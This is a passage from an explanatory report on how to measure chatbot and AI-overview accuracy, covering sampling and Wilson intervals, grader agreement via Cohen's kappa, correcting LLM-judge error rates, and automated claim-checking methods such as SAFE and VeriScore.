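1. **Define the population of questions** that the rate should describe, such as health questions typed into Google in the United States, and draw a random sample from it.
2. **Record the product, version, date, place, language and settings.** Wilde and colleagues reached the chatbots through developer connections, with high reasoning effort and an instruction to admit uncertainty. Someone using a free app might get different answers.
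3. **Ask each question several times in fresh sessions.** Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart, according to the New York Times article on Oumi's test, which the Miami Herald also carried. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes summaries that changed with each repeated image search.
4. **Split each answer into atomic claims**, and record which answer each came from so that both rates can be calculated.
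5. **Judge truth and support separately.** Check truth against the best available evidence and support against copies of the cited pages, saved when the chatbot answered.
6. **Record how serious each error is, what the answer omits and whether the chatbot declined.** In the health study, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, so counting false statements alone would have missed most of the problem.
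7. **Have two people grade the same sample independently**, and report how often they agree. If a model grades the rest, measure its mistakes against theirs.
8. **Give the same questions to people using ordinary search**, and grade their answers by the same rules.

### Sampling and intervals

A small sample leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Diakopoulos found errors in 7 of Bing's 15 answers, or 47%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One such method, the Wilson interval, works well with small samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* answers, with *z* = 1.96, it is

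(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 7 errors in 15 answers, this gives 47.3% plus or minus 22.5 points, or about 25% to 70%. If the true rate is near 10%, a sample of about 400 answers narrows the margin to plus or minus three points.

Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, asking 100 questions ten times each gives only about as much information as asking 180 different questions once. Claims from the same answer are also correlated, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions, with all their answers and claims.

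A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but not for bias in which answers were assessed. Oumi began with 4,326 questions, but its published breakdown covers only the 1,609 overviews it could assess. The margin of error on its 91% accuracy figure is about 1.4 points, but nobody knows whether the excluded overviews were equally accurate.

The reported decline in support is based on even fewer cases. According to the Miami Herald article, 37% of correct overviews were not fully supported in October and 56% in February. But in Oumi's chart, those figures are shares of all 158 overviews that it could compare between the two rounds. As shares of correct overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%. The Wilson intervals for the shares in the chart are 30% to 45% and 48% to 64%. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase, even though the sample was much smaller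 than the number of searches.

### How far graders agree

Two graders can agree often without judging well. If nearly every claim is supported, two people who mark everything "supported" without reading it will agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

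Agnoli and colleagues compared their classifier with human coders on 100 statements. The coders labelled 67 as supported and the classifier labelled 54, and their labels matched on 81. By chance, both would label a statement supported 36% of the time (0.67 × 0.54) and unsupported 15% of the time (0.33 × 0.46), for a total of 51%. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.61. In another check, a program and human coders agreed for 86% of pages on whether the page presented itself as a supplement to a doctor. Kappa was only 0.26, because most pages did, which put chance agreement at about 81%.

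People seem to agree more about whether a source supports a claim than about whether the claim is true. The two annotators who checked labels for Xu and colleagues worked from the cited pages and written definitions, and reached a kappa of 0.94. The fact-checkers for Wilde and colleagues had to find their own evidence, and scored 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence justified "most" in the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit.

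Clearer instructions can increase agreement. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Disagreement among people also limits how closely a model can be expected to match their verdicts. In the health study, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

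High agreement between AI graders is weaker evidence, because models that make the same mistake also agree. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the three models that graded free-form answers were unanimous on 94.7% of them, but they only had to compare each one with a known correct answer.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 4% of right ones. If the true error rate is *t*, the grader will flag 0.90*t* + 0.04(1 − *t*) of all answers. An observed rate of 9% then implies

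*t* = (0.09 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.058

The true rate is about 5.8%, and roughly four in ten of the flagged answers were right.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The paper shows that an imperfect grader tends to make very accurate systems look worse than they are and very inaccurate ones look better. It also notes that the grader's error rates are estimates from a limited number of hand-checked answers. If the 90% and 4% above came from 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the paper's formula would put the true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%, and grading more answers by machine would not narrow that range.

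Agnoli and colleagues applied the correction to real data. Their classifier recognised 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported, and 30 of the 33 that people considered unsupported. The correction raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%. It also widened the 95% interval from about two percentage points to 23 (45.3% to 68.6%), which better reflects the uncertainty from hand-checking only 100 statements.

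The correction can also make results worse. It divides by the grader's catch rate minus its false alarm rate, which is 0.86 in the example above. If a weak grader brings this number close to zero, small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the number can vary with the model under test. For biology questions, it was 0.09 when the grader assessed one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one model's correction to both can reverse their ranking, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons the reversed ranking looked reliable.

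Researchers who compare chatbots should check the grader separately for each chatbot. Wilde and colleagues report their grader's agreement with experts only for all the chatbots combined, so readers can't tell whether it graded Claude's style more harshly than ChatGPT's.

### Automatic claim checking

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *FActScore*, published in 2023, split biographies written by language models into atomic facts and checked them against Wikipedia. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's method of extracting facts worked only on biographies.

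*SAFE* followed in 2024 and covered more subjects. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references such as "he", and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs web searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. *VeriScore* argues that the relevance step also discards many verifiable claims, so the score describes only part of the answer. Its own method extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

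*Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs *VeriScore* with GPT-5, sets out its two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all extracted claims

recall = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

*K* is the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain. If *K* is 10 and an answer has 12 claims, 9 of them supported, precision is 75% (9/12) and recall is 90% (9/10). Including recall in the score keeps a chatbot from scoring high with a single safe sentence.

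*VeriScore* sets *K* to the median number of claims extracted from answers to the same set of questions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that this median doesn't reflect how much there is to say, and reports the number of supported claims instead. Neither measure shows whether a particular fact was left out, because ten correct but trivial claims count as much as ten important ones.

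Newer methods mostly improve individual steps. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two such methods. *VeriFact* adds context to claims that are unclear by themselves. *FaStFact* skips the search when the checking model is already confident about a claim, and otherwise reads longer parts of documents instead of short extracts from search results. Skipping searches saves money, but the checker then relies on its training, which may be out of date in the same way as the chatbot's.

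Checkers that have to judge whether a claim is true still agree moderately with people. Wilde and colleagues built a judge that can search the web. It scored 0.69 against expert verdicts, on the same kind of scale as the physicians' test, and was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and other experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or there was a real ambiguity. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Adding these cases to the false claims that the judge flagged correctly, Wilde and colleagues consider about 85% of its "false" verdicts right or defensible.

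This finding suggests that some of the judge's apparent mistakes were really mistakes by the experts. But "defensible" is a lenient label, and a chatbot loses marks for every claim it covers.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 4% of claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 4% of true claims, fewer than half of its flags are correct. The test set for the *NewsBench* judge was designed to have 20% false claims, but the judge found at most 4.3% in the chatbots' answers, so its flags may be less reliable on those answers than in the test.

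A checker that searches the web can find the same hoax that the chatbot found. If it looks up whether Donald Trump died of rabies and retrieves the article from WKNA49, it may confirm the claim. For questions that few reliable pages answer, a person still needs to judge the sources.

### Comparison with ordinary search

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* argues that what matters is whether users end up with more correct information than they would without the overviews. A 9% error rate isn't enough to determine this, because it would be an improvement if people using ordinary search got 15% of the same questions wrong, but worse if they got only 4% wrong.

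The studies in the table did not measure this. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied, but clicks and satisfaction don't show whether people got the right answer.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a search chatbot or to a results page without AI summaries, and give both groups the same questions. Each person would write down an answer, how sure they were and which pages they had opened. Graders would then judge the answers without knowing which group wrote them. This would take into account the chatbot errors that users catch, as well as the mistakes people make when they skim a page or trust a headline. The test would need many participants, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 9% and 12% requires about 1,600 independent answers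 from each group.
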